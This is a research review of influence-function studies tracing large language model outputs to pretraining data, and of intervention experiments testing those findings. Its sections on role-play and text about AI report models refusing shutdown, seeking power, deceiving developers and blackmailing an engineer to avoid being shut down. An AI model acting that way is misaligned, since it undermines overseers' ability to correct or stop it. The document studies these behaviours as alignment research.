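Retraining a model with tens of billions of parameters takes so much computation that researchers have mostly studied such models by ranking documents with influence functions and reading the top-ranked ones. The two main studies used models from the AI companies Anthropic and Cohere. Grosse and colleagues examined whether the Anthropic models' responses splice together training passages or draw on something more general. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined the same question about the Cohere models' mathematical reasoning. A high benchmark score may not show that a model can solve new problems, because benchmark questions often leak into the training data.

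### Searching a pretraining corpus

Grosse and colleagues studied four pretrained models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Some queries were simple completions, such as "Inflation is often measured using", and others were answers from an early version of Anthropic's assistant. The measured output was the log-probability of the response given the prompt. Unlike the four models, the assistant was fine-tuned, and it was also larger, so the team present their results as showing how a response entered the model's initial repertoire, rather than why the assistant gave that response rather than another.

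Calculating the gradient of every sequence in the corpus for one query would take about as much computation as pretraining. The first of the team's two shortcuts was a text-search filter, a variant of BM25, that picked the 10,000 sequences sharing the most words with the query. This filter misses sequences that affect the response without sharing the query's words, which are the kind the team most wanted to find.

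The second shortcut, query batching, computes each training gradient once and compares it with many stored query gradients. To fit them in memory, the team compressed each query gradient with a low-rank approximation. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 16,384, the full gradient has 67 million entries, while a rank-32 approximation needs $32 \times (4{,}096 + 16{,}384) = 655{,}360$ numbers, about a hundredth as many. The compression had little effect on the scores. The team could then scan at least 10 million unfiltered sequences of 512 tokens each, about 5 billion tokens. They still expect to have missed sequences more influential than the ones they found.

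### The check on EK-FAC

The team tested EK-FAC against the proximal Bregman response function, the small change around the finished model that influence functions estimate, rather than against retraining. Most tests used small networks. The only language model tested had 810 million parameters, and the team used five queries and had to approximate the target by running many optimisation steps. EK-FAC matched the target about as well as LiSSA did, in far less time, and better than the gradient dot product.

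The team did not run this test on the three larger models, although the most striking findings come from the largest. The 52-billion-parameter model needed a further approximation, which splits each layer's curvature matrices into two blocks. The team checked this approximation on the 810-million-parameter model, where it slightly lowered the correlation with the full calculation. They say they did not study how well the target itself captures what happens in training.

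### Many sequences with small effects

A score of 1 means that adding a copy of the sequence to the training data would raise the log-probability of the response by 1, making it about 2.7 times as probable. When Grosse and colleagues analysed eight queries on the largest model, no sequence scored above 1, and few scored above 0.1. Since a typical response has a log-probability far below −1, they concluded that these responses came from the combined effect of many sequences.

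Influence was still unequal. On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. The top 500 scores out of 5 million roughly followed a power law, in which the number of sequences falls by a fixed factor each time the score doubles. A statistical test rejected this fit for two of the eight queries, and another was right at the cutoff. For a query about shutting down the assistant, the fitted exponent was 2.28. Under the convention that matches the paper's statements about infinite variance, sequences with at least ten times a given score are about $10^{1.28} = 19$ times as rare as sequences with at least that score. A larger scan would therefore probably find sequences with higher scores.

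To test whether the method could detect copying, the team used six queries that quote famous passages, such as the Gettysburg Address. The most influential sequences always contained the passage itself. The team also examined numerous ordinary responses from the assistant, without giving a count, and found no clear case in which it had copied a whole sentence or the flow of ideas in a paragraph. They do not rule out that the model memorised text in subtler ways.

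### More abstract matches in larger models

The claim that influence becomes more abstract with scale comes mainly from reading the most influential sequences for the smallest and largest models. In the shutdown query, the assistant refuses to consent to being turned off and says it would like to continue existing. For the smallest model, all the top 20 sequences shared short phrases with the query but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops in the American colonies. For the largest model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal asks its crew why they must leave, and the second was about a man struggling to survive in a desert.

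In another query, the assistant described Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister. The smallest model's top 50 sequences all contained keywords from the response, such as "Nickelback", while the largest model's top 50 were satire, fake news and parodies. For a word problem about selling hair clips, the smallest model's list included a legal dispute over the clips on a lift, and the largest model's list included worked mathematics. The team saw a similar difference between the models for a binary-search program whose variable names they had disguised.

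Simple facts were an exception. For the query about inflation, even the smallest model's top sequences often contained the answer, "the Consumer Price Index". Chang and colleagues later found that influential passages state the fact more often as models grow. The two findings are compatible, because a passage that matches a factual query more closely in meaning usually gives the answer.

These comparisons involve some selection. The paper illustrates the pattern with a handful of queries and doesn't always show the top-ranked sequence. Unless noted otherwise, the team also set aside sequences whose influence was concentrated on a few tokens. If $a$ is the list of a sequence's token-level influences, they treated the sequence as spurious when

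$$\frac{\lVert a \rVert_2}{\lVert a \rVert_1} > \frac{2}{3}.$$

The ratio is 1 if one token carries all the influence, 0.71 if two tokens share it equally and 0.58 if three do. The team don't know whether these sequences are errors in the calculation or real influences. If some are real, the filter makes the lists look more meaningful than they are.

Crowdworkers also read the top few sequences for seven queries and judged most of them relevant. Sindlinger and colleagues summarise the study as finding that influence follows surface features rather than meaning. That describes the smallest model well, but Grosse and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite about the largest.

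### Languages and layers

The finding about languages rests on two queries, the one about shutdown and one about the composition of water. For each model, the team took the ten English sequences with the most influence on each query, translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and computed the influence of the same sequences on the translations. That influence was close to zero for the smallest model and grew with model size. The experiment covers only sequences chosen for their influence on the English queries, so it doesn't show which Korean or Turkish documents might have had more influence on the translations.

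The finding about layers rests on more evidence. EK-FAC treats the layers as independent, so each score is a sum of contributions from different layers. For the largest model, the team averaged these contributions over the top 500 sequences for 50 queries and found them spread almost evenly through the network. But influence for simple facts and famous quotations was concentrated in the upper layers, and influence for mathematics, code and translation in the middle ones.

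The team then recomputed the rankings using only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers. The middle layers tended to give the most abstract matches. For the inflation query, the top sequence from the middle layers discussed several economic indicators without containing the phrase "Consumer Price Index". The paper shows results for two queries, and the team re-ranked only the 10,000 sequences that had already scored highest, to save computation. The scores leave out the attention layers, which move information between tokens, so influence that is spread evenly through the measured parameters may not be spread evenly through the whole model.

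### Word order

In the most influential sequences for "The first President of the United States was", the team noticed that the office nearly always came before the name "George Washington". They tested this with invented facts, such as that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. They wrote sequences that expressed the fact in different ways and computed each one's influence without training on any of them.

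Influence stayed high for rewordings of the sentence that kept the office before the name, but fell sharply when the name came first. Deleting the office from the reversed sentence made no further difference, so the remaining influence seems to have come from the name alone. A second invented fact, about the composition of a substance called gleem, gave the same result.

They saw a similar effect for a query that translates English into Mandarin. Most of the 100 most influential sequences had the English first, and reversing the order reduced their influence. They reported a reduction by a factor of at least ten, but in their printed example the score falls from 0.116 to 0.030, a factor of about four. A Mandarin-only version scored 0.020, so most of the remaining influence in that example could come from the Mandarin text alone.

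Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model's lower layers represent the text it has already read and its upper layers form detailed predictions. Training on "George Washington was the first President" would then update how the lower layers represent the name and how the upper layers predict the office. A query that gives the office first needs the lower layers to represent the office and the upper layers to predict the name. They stress that the experiment concerns influence functions rather than the full training process. A model might learn to generalise across word orders through nonlinear changes that a first-order estimate misses.

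### Role-play

In three queries, the assistant behaved like a misaligned AI. It refused to be shut down in one, planned to make paperclips until resources ran out in another, and said its goal was to become superintelligent and gain power in the third. For the largest model, the most influential training sequences for the shutdown query were largely science fiction in which an AI behaves like a living thing, often with a desire to survive. For the other two queries, nearly all were articles about catastrophic risks from powerful AI. None of the sequences contained sentences nearly identical to the response.

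The team interpret this as imitation at a high level of abstraction. They call it weak evidence against the alternative, that the model was working out a plan for an agent with goals. If it had been, training text about complex plans might have ranked highly, and they saw none that did. But they acknowledge that a general planning ability could come from so many sequences that none would stand out.

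As with the unsafe responses in DATE-LM, these scores could reflect a response's topic and wording rather than its attitude. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kowal and colleagues that found this kind of problem when measuring influence on the loss, which turned up examples tied to generic concepts in the query. Measuring influence on an output designed to capture the trait of interest turned up examples of that trait more directly.

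### One procedure, many questions

Ruis and colleagues studied two models from Cohere's Command R series, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, both pretrained on the same data. They drew six documents from each training batch, for a total of 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, or about 2.5 billion tokens. They computed the curvature and the document gradients on the pretrained models, but took the responses and query gradients from versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. The calculation ignores the influence of the fine-tuning data.

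Each model had 40 factual and 40 reasoning queries. The reasoning queries for the 7B model were 20 two-step arithmetic problems, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and 20 questions about the slope of a line. The 35B model had the same slope questions and 20 linear equations. Each model was right at least 80% of the time on its reasoning tasks. The team chose the factual queries so that each model got half of them wrong.

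They first correlated the influence scores of all 5 million documents between every pair of queries. The scores were positively correlated for many pairs from the same reasoning task, most strongly for queries about slopes on the 35B model. Most pairs of factual queries showed no such correlation. The team concluded that documents carry procedural knowledge, or knowledge of how to solve a type of problem, which helps with any question of that type regardless of its numbers.

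The reported p-values, all below $4 \times 10^{-8}$, are little evidence that the correlations are strong, because with 5 million documents a correlation of only 0.0025 would be that significant if the documents were independent. A better argument comes from a set of control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning, because their scores were mostly uncorrelated. After inspecting examples, the team attributed most of the correlation between reasoning questions to the procedure and some of it to the formatting of the reasoning steps.

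They also measured the documents' total influence. Because responses differ in length and predictability, they divided each score by the response's information content, $-\log p$, in nats. A response with probability $e^{-5}$, for example, contains 5 nats, so a score of 0.05 becomes 0.01 per nat. Influence per nat was usually lower for reasoning than for facts and varied less from query to query, especially on the 35B model. The team interprets this to mean that reasoning depends less on any single document, while a factual answer may depend on a few specific documents that a random sample can easily miss.

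However, on the 35B model, the top documents held a larger share of the total positive influence for reasoning than for facts. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread its influence over more documents. They also warn that the result could be noise, because the top document for the most extreme reasoning query was unrelated to the question.

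### Answers and methods in the top documents

The team then looked for the answer to each query in its 500 most influential documents, the top 0.01% of the sample. They used keywords and a larger model, Command R+, to find candidates and checked these by hand. For reasoning questions, they also counted an answer as found if its separate steps appeared in different documents. They searched the top 100 documents for explanations of how to calculate a slope.

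| | 7B | 35B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual queries with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning queries with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope queries with the method in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Total appearances of such documents | 38 | 51 |

(The 7.4% is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the answer appeared for two reasoning queries, which would be 5% of 40.)

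The lower factual figure for the 35B model may reflect harder questions, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened. Some of the factual answers appeared in Spanish or Portuguese documents, which fits Grosse and colleagues' finding that influence crosses languages.

The low figures for reasoning are informative only if the sample contained the answers. In a random part of the sample, the team found documents outside the top 500 that answered reasoning steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic queries, but a full answer for only one. For slopes and equations, they found answers to only three steps. The evidence that the models had the answers available but didn't rely on them is therefore reasonable for arithmetic and weak for the other two tasks.

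The slope documents are the most concrete evidence of procedural knowledge. The team read the top 100 lists and found 20 different documents that gave the method for calculating a slope, seven in code and 13 as equations. The same documents appeared repeatedly, and on the 35B model eight documents accounted for all 51 appearances.

Code was also overrepresented among influential documents for reasoning queries. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were about ten times as common near the top of the rankings as in the training data, and other code sources were twice as common. The same was true near the bottom, where documents make the response less probable. So code seems to matter a lot for these queries, but the rankings don't show that adding more of it would improve the model's reasoning. Ruis and colleagues leave open which kinds of code help and which hurt.

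### Rare documents and a check by retraining

Ruis and colleagues discuss a possibility that would reverse their conclusion: for reasoning, the models might rely on documents so rare that the sample contained almost none of them. The top-ranked documents would then be relatively unimportant, and the missing ones might contain the answers. They think this is unlikely because the top documents were clearly relevant, the scores were correlated within tasks, and many of the answers were in the sample but did not rank highly. They also argue that a model would hardly need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers. They describe their results as evidence rather than proof and limit them to simple mathematics.

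They did retrain models to test EK-FAC, but only on fine-tuning data. In each experiment they ranked the fine-tuning examples by their influence on 50 validation examples, deleted the top $k$ and fine-tuned again with five seeds. They compared EK-FAC with single-checkpoint TracIn, which is the gradient dot product. The table shows the largest deletion in each experiment. Higher perplexity means worse predictions.

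| Model and data | Deleted | Measure | Random | TracIn | EK-FAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 300 of 4,656 | Perplexity | 22.15 | 22.45 | 23.05 |
| 7B model, DROP (reading comprehension) | 2,000 of 8,000 | Accuracy | 57% | 43% | 38% |
| 7B model, RACE (multiple choice) | 2,500 of 10,000 | Accuracy | 81% | 79% | 74% |

Deleting the examples EK-FAC selected hurt performance more than deleting random ones in all three experiments, which shows that its scores can identify examples that affect accuracy as well as loss. Its advantage over TracIn is clear on WikiText-2 but less certain for accuracy. On DROP, the five-point gap is only about one and a half standard errors if the reported margins are standard deviations over the five runs. The 7B model in these experiments was an earlier one, Command 2, and none of the deletions involved the arithmetic, slope or equation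 queries. The team suggest repeating the test on part of a 7B model's pretraining data, but say this would be extremely expensive.

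## Which of these findings have been confirmed by intervention

Neither the Anthropic team nor the Cohere team changed the pretraining data behind the responses they studied. Other researchers have tested some of the same findings by changing training data, mostly in smaller models or in fine-tuning. Their experiments test general claims, such as the claim that stories about AI affect how a model acts when it plays an AI. They don't show that the stories at the top of an influence ranking caused a particular response, because the general claim can be true even if the ranking is wrong about which documents mattered. Testing whether those stories caused the response would require removing them from the training data.

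### Word order

Grosse and colleagues found that a passage had little influence on a query when the two gave the halves of a fact in opposite orders. If that reflects how models learn, training on "A is B" should not help a model complete "B is". *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested this at about the same time by training models and then questioning them, so its evidence doesn't depend on influence scores or on any approximation of the Hessian.

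The researchers invented celebrities, such as a composer named Uriah Hawthorne, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts written only with the name first and 30 written only with the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. Another 30 facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so the model could learn that such facts hold both ways. The table shows how often the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, answered correctly.

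| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

(The 50.0% is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.)

A model might still have learned something about the reverse direction without producing the right answer, so the team compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set, using three seeds at each of four model sizes. The correct name was not significantly more probable in any of the 12 models, and in 11 of them it was slightly less probable. The reported p-values imply a standard error of usually about half a nat, so a single test would miss a rise of one nat about half the time. But the names started from a log-probability of around −10, and training in the matching order made the model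 produce them almost every time, which takes a rise of many nats. Any reverse effect was therefore far smaller than the forward one, as expected from the influence scores.

More training data, different hyperparameters and a switch to Llama-7B made no difference. In another experiment, the team taught Llama models of up to 30 billion parameters which answer to give to each question. Accuracy was above 80% when the instructions put the question first and below 7% when they put the answer first.

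The evidence from real facts is weaker. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the child from the parent only 33% of the time. The researchers don't know what GPT-4 trained on, and they asked for the child only in pairs where GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly, which favours the parent direction.

A very small model shows why retraining and influence functions should agree here. Suppose the model is a table of numbers $W$, in which row $i$ determines the probabilities of the words that can follow word $i$:

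$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{W_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{W_{ik}}}.$$

The loss for predicting B after A is $-\log p_{AB}$. Its derivative with respect to $W_{ij}$ is zero in every row except A's, where it is $p_{Aj} - 1$ for $j = B$ and $p_{Aj}$ for every other word. Training on "A B" therefore changes only row A, while the query "B A" depends only on row B. The two gradients have no non-zero entries in common, so their dot product is zero. It stays zero when the inverse Hessian is included, because each term of the training loss involves only one row. Retraining gives the same result, since row B stays the same however often "A B" appears in the training data.

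Real language models share parameters between words, so a zero effect isn't guaranteed. However, *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) describes an earlier proof that a simplified one-layer language model has the same asymmetry. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in another simplified model, training only on the forward direction gives the correct reverse answer no advantage.

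The reversal curse can largely disappear when training requires the model to predict A from B. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversed task for GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, compared with 0% for Llama. The paper's fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did much better on reversal tasks. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two kinds of training that hide words and ask the model to restore them. The models succeeded only when training made them predict the entity that the reverse question asks for. Even then, they seemed to store the two directions as separate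 entries.

These experiments therefore confirm the general claim for facts learned by ordinary left-to-right training, in a model larger than any that Grosse and colleagues studied. Most of this evidence comes from fine-tuning, but Berglund and colleagues report that Allen-Zhu and Li found the same complete failure in models trained from scratch. None of these experiments removed the passages about George Washington that first drew attention to word order. They also didn't test the similar finding about translation. That would require training a model on English followed by Mandarin and testing it in the other direction.

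### Text about AI systems

The influence rankings attributed the assistant's refusal to be shut down largely to science fiction about AI. If such text contributes to the refusal, removing it from the pretraining data should make a model less likely to resist shutdown, and adding more of it should make resistance more likely.

The most direct test so far is in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text. One model used the ordinary data. For the second, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI, including fictional characters such as Hal-9000. The other two had about 1% extra synthetic documents about AIs facing high-stakes choices, with the AIs acting badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

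The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving the developers, and would help an AI pursue its own goals. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios, with thousands of documents for each. Another 1,503 scenarios had none. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

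| Pretraining data | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the 45% doesn't by itself show that ordinary web text made the model favour misaligned actions. The differences between the models are better evidence. Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to scenarios without documents of their own. Adding bad examples had a small effect that didn't carry over.

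The team trained only one model for each dataset, because each training run took about 20,000 GPU-hours. Their error bars therefore cover variation in question wording but not in training seed. Seed noise could explain the rise from 45% to 51%, but is much less likely to explain the fall to 9%. The documents about well-behaved AI may also have taught the model to pick whichever option sounds more responsible, which would help on both sets of scenarios.

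The models then went through the same post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model pretrained on bad examples also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one, which complicates the prediction that more text about misaligned AI leads to a more misaligned assistant. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target.

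Anthropic has run related experiments on models closer to those it deploys. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which Claude can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (the principles Anthropic wants it to follow), together with stories about well-behaved AI, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, training on 14 million tokens of stories alone, none written to be about blackmail, also reduced misaligned behaviour. The comparison model in that experiment received no extra training, so some of the improvement could have come from training on additional fiction of any kind.

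Kutasov and colleagues think Claude most likely learned from science fiction to expect bad behaviour from AI characters. However, they added stories of good behaviour and did not remove stories of bad behaviour. Good examples could reduce blackmail whatever had caused it, so the experiment shows that stories can change the behaviour but doesn't identify its source.

Another result from the same study suggests that resemblance to a test is an unreliable guide to which training data improved a model's behaviour on it. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised a user facing an ethical dilemma reduced misaligned behaviour as much as training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios built to resemble the test, in which the AI itself faced the dilemma. A reader looking through the training data for the source of the improvement might well have overlooked the advice conversations.

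*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes the intervention closest to the shutdown query. It reports fine-tuning models on single replies that treat shutdown as a loss, such as of accumulated context and unfinished work, then testing them in 36 interactive scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events. Training on replies rewritten to include such arguments produced the strongest self-preservation. However, this trains models directly on the behaviour, whereas the influence rankings pointed to fiction that describes it.

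#### When the model sees the text

Tice and colleagues found that most of the benefit remained when they added the good examples only near the end of pretraining. After post-training, the misalignment rate was 13.2% with examples throughout and 15.2% with examples only in a short extra stage at the end. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found that timing mattered much more. They inserted short first-person comments, written by an AI with a particular set of values, into about 10% of the pretraining documents. They trained some models with the comments throughout pretraining and others with the comments only in its final stage, using the same tokens for both groups.

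On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, early insertion beat late insertion by about 4 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and by 19 points for one with 3 billion. Late insertion was no better than leaving the comments out. But late insertion worked at least as well as early insertion for resistance to jailbreaks.

The two studies used different kinds of text, so their results may both be right. Tice and colleagues added documents about AIs in situations like the test, while Minder and colleagues added an AI's own comments on ordinary and harmful web pages. If timing does matter this much, that is a problem for influence functions computed only from the final model, because they ignore the order of training.

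#### Which documents, and imitation or planning

Text about AI can clearly change how a model acts when it plays an AI. The evidence is strong for adding good examples and weaker for removing existing text. We still don't know whether the particular passages in the rankings mattered. Tice and colleagues' blocklist targeted Hal-9000, and a scene with Hal was the top-ranked passage for the shutdown query on the largest model. But the blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, so the scene was a tiny part of what it removed.

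Other highly ranked passages did not involve AI, such as the one about the man in the desert and another in which the body parts of a chronically ill person argue with each other. A filter for text about AI would probably keep both. Testing whether they contributed to the assistant's wish to continue existing would require removing stories about survival and suffering while keeping stories about AI.

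The experiments also don't settle whether the assistant was imitating characters or working out a plan for an agent with goals. Imitation easily explains the results, but a model planning for such an agent could take the agent's goals from stories about AI, in which case changing the stories would also change its behaviour.

### Worked procedures and code

Ruis and colleagues concluded that models learn to solve simple mathematical problems from documents that show the method, rather than from those that contain the answers. If so, a model pretrained without explanations of how to calculate a slope should do worse on slope questions, even if the corpus still contained the answers. Removing the answers and keeping the explanations should do much less harm. The team's own retraining experiments didn't test these predictions.

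Deleting only the 20 identified slope documents would be a poor test, because they came from a sample of about 2.5 billion tokens. If the full corpus had a trillion tokens, for example, it would contain about 400 times as many, or 8,000, and the model could learn the method from the rest. An experimenter would need to find nearly every explanation of the method, including computer code that calculates slopes. The experimenter should also remove an equal amount of other mathematical text from the control model's training data, because removing any mathematics might lower accuracy.

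The closest evidence comes from grammar. When Dai and colleagues removed training sentences that EK-FAC ranked highly but that lacked the tested construction, their 67-million-parameter models got worse at all 15 grammatical phenomena. Text that doesn't contain the answer can therefore matter, and influence functions can identify it. But grammar in a small model is only loosely comparable to arithmetic in a model with 7 or 35 billion parameters.

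Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) directly tested the general claim that code contributes to reasoning. In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, they pretrained models of 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters with and without code. Adding code improved natural-language reasoning scores by up to 8.2% in relative terms. This supports the claim, though on broader tasks than those Ruis and colleagues used.

In the influence rankings, code was overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful documents. If the rankings are right, removing the code ranked as helpful should make correct responses less probable, and removing the code ranked as harmful should make them more probable. Comparing models trained with and without code can't test this, because leaving out all code removes both kinds at once.

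### The language of training

Grosse and colleagues found that English passages influenced Korean and Turkish versions of the same queries, and that this influence grew with model size. Neither they nor Ruis and colleagues varied the language in which a model learned something.

The design of the reversal experiments would suit this question. An experimenter could invent facts, state each one only in English or only in Korean, and ask about it in both languages. If the finding holds, models should answer some questions correctly in the other language, and larger models should answer more of them correctly. Because larger models may learn any fact better, the experimenter should compare accuracy in the other language with accuracy in the original language at each model size. The experimenter should also take care with names, because a model can link "Zorald Pfaff" in a Korean question to the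 English text by matching the Latin letters.

Real facts would be harder to use. A multilingual corpus probably states the composition of water in each of its languages, so removing the English statements could leave the model's Korean answer unchanged even if they had contributed to it.

Some training carries over between languages, since a multilingual model fine-tuned on English examples of a task can often do the task in other languages. That makes the general claim plausible, but it isn't evidence that facts carry over in the same way or that the English passages in the rankings affected the Korean and Turkish responses.

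### More abstract matches in larger models

The claim that influence becomes more abstract with scale is the hardest to test, because it compares models of different sizes. Sindlinger and colleagues provide some evidence from small models. As the training budget grew, the sentences K-FAC ranked highest for reflexives included more partial matches. But the study removed only sentences with the full property, so it shows a shift in influence scores without measuring how the partial matches affect the model.

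Their models are also too small to settle a claim about a model with 52 billion parameters. The largest had 356 million, less than half the size of the smallest model that Grosse and colleagues compared, so the experiments were entirely below the range over which the change is supposed to happen. Going from 125 million to 356 million parameters multiplies the size by 2.8, while going from 356 million to 52 billion multiplies it by 146. The second increase is nearly five times as large on a logarithmic scale, and a trend could easily stop or reverse within it.

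Sindlinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether the patterns they found hold at larger scale. They cite the Anthropic and Cohere studies as a reason to think they do, so citing their study as confirmation of the Anthropic finding would be partly circular.

Interventions have given mixed results on whether larger models generalise better from their training data. Minder and colleagues found that the advantage of early insertion on unfamiliar dilemmas grew with scale, which might mean that the larger model generalised more from the same kind of text. But they tested only two sizes, and the larger model also trained on five times as many tokens. Berglund and colleagues, by contrast, saw no improvement between 350 million and 175 billion parameters in reversing facts, a simple form of generalisation.

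The change in the rankings could also come partly from cross-entropy gradients, which are small for tokens that a model already predicts well. Suppose a small model gives each token of a common phrase shared with the query a probability of 0.2, and a large model gives it 0.9. The phrase's weight, $1 - p$, falls from 0.8 to 0.1, so passages that only share the phrase would tend to drop in the ranking and passages with a related theme would rise. The new ranking would correctly describe the effect of training on one more copy of the phrase, but it would not show that the large model relied less on such phrases while it was learning.

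A direct test would train three models at each size: one on the full corpus, one without the passages that share words with a set of queries, and one without an equal amount of text that shares only the queries' theme. If influence becomes more abstract with scale, removing the thematic text should do relatively more harm in larger models. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. Scaling up from the 20,000 GPU-hours Tice and colleagues needed, a 52-billion-parameter model would take about 150,000 GPU-hours for the same amount of text, so the three models would take about 450,000.

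### Influence spread over many documents

Grosse and colleagues also concluded that ordinary responses depend on many sequences with small effects. Removal experiments on small models are consistent with this. When the experiment was repeated on FTRACE-TREX, EK-FAC selected 11,522 examples for 50 facts, or about 230 per fact, and the model retrained without them still answered roughly 40% of the questions. This evidence is only indirect, because the model may have learned some of those facts in pretraining. It also concerns short factual answers rather than an assistant's longer responses.

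### Verdicts

None of these experiments removed the documents that influence functions ranked highest for the Anthropic and Cohere models' responses, so the verdicts below apply only to the general claims.

| Finding | Intervention | Largest model tested | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fact learned in one word order doesn't transfer to the other | Fine-tuning on invented facts in one order (Berglund and colleagues) | 175 billion parameters | Confirmed for left-to-right training |
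| Translation examples have less influence in the reverse direction | None | None | Untested |
| Text about AI affects how a model acts as an AI | Pretraining with such text added or removed (Tice and colleagues); further training on stories and principles (Kutasov and colleagues) | 6.9 billion for pretraining; Claude models of unpublished size for further training | Confirmed for adding good examples; supported by one run for removing existing text |
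| Misaligned role-play is imitation rather than planning | None that separates the two | None | Untested |
| Models learn simple mathematics from worked procedures | None on mathematics; removal of indirect evidence for grammar (Dai and colleagues) | 67 million, for grammar | Untested for mathematics |
| Code contributes to reasoning | Pretraining with and without code (Aryabumi and colleagues) | 2.8 billion | Supported indirectly |
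| Influence crosses languages, more so in larger models | None by either team | None | Untested for facts and for growth with size |
| Influence becomes more abstract with scale | Filtered corpora, without removing the partial matches (Sindlinger and colleagues) | 356 million | Untested at the relevant sizes |
| Responses depend on many documents with small effects | Removal of top-ranked examples on FTRACE-TREX | 300 million | Supported indirectly |
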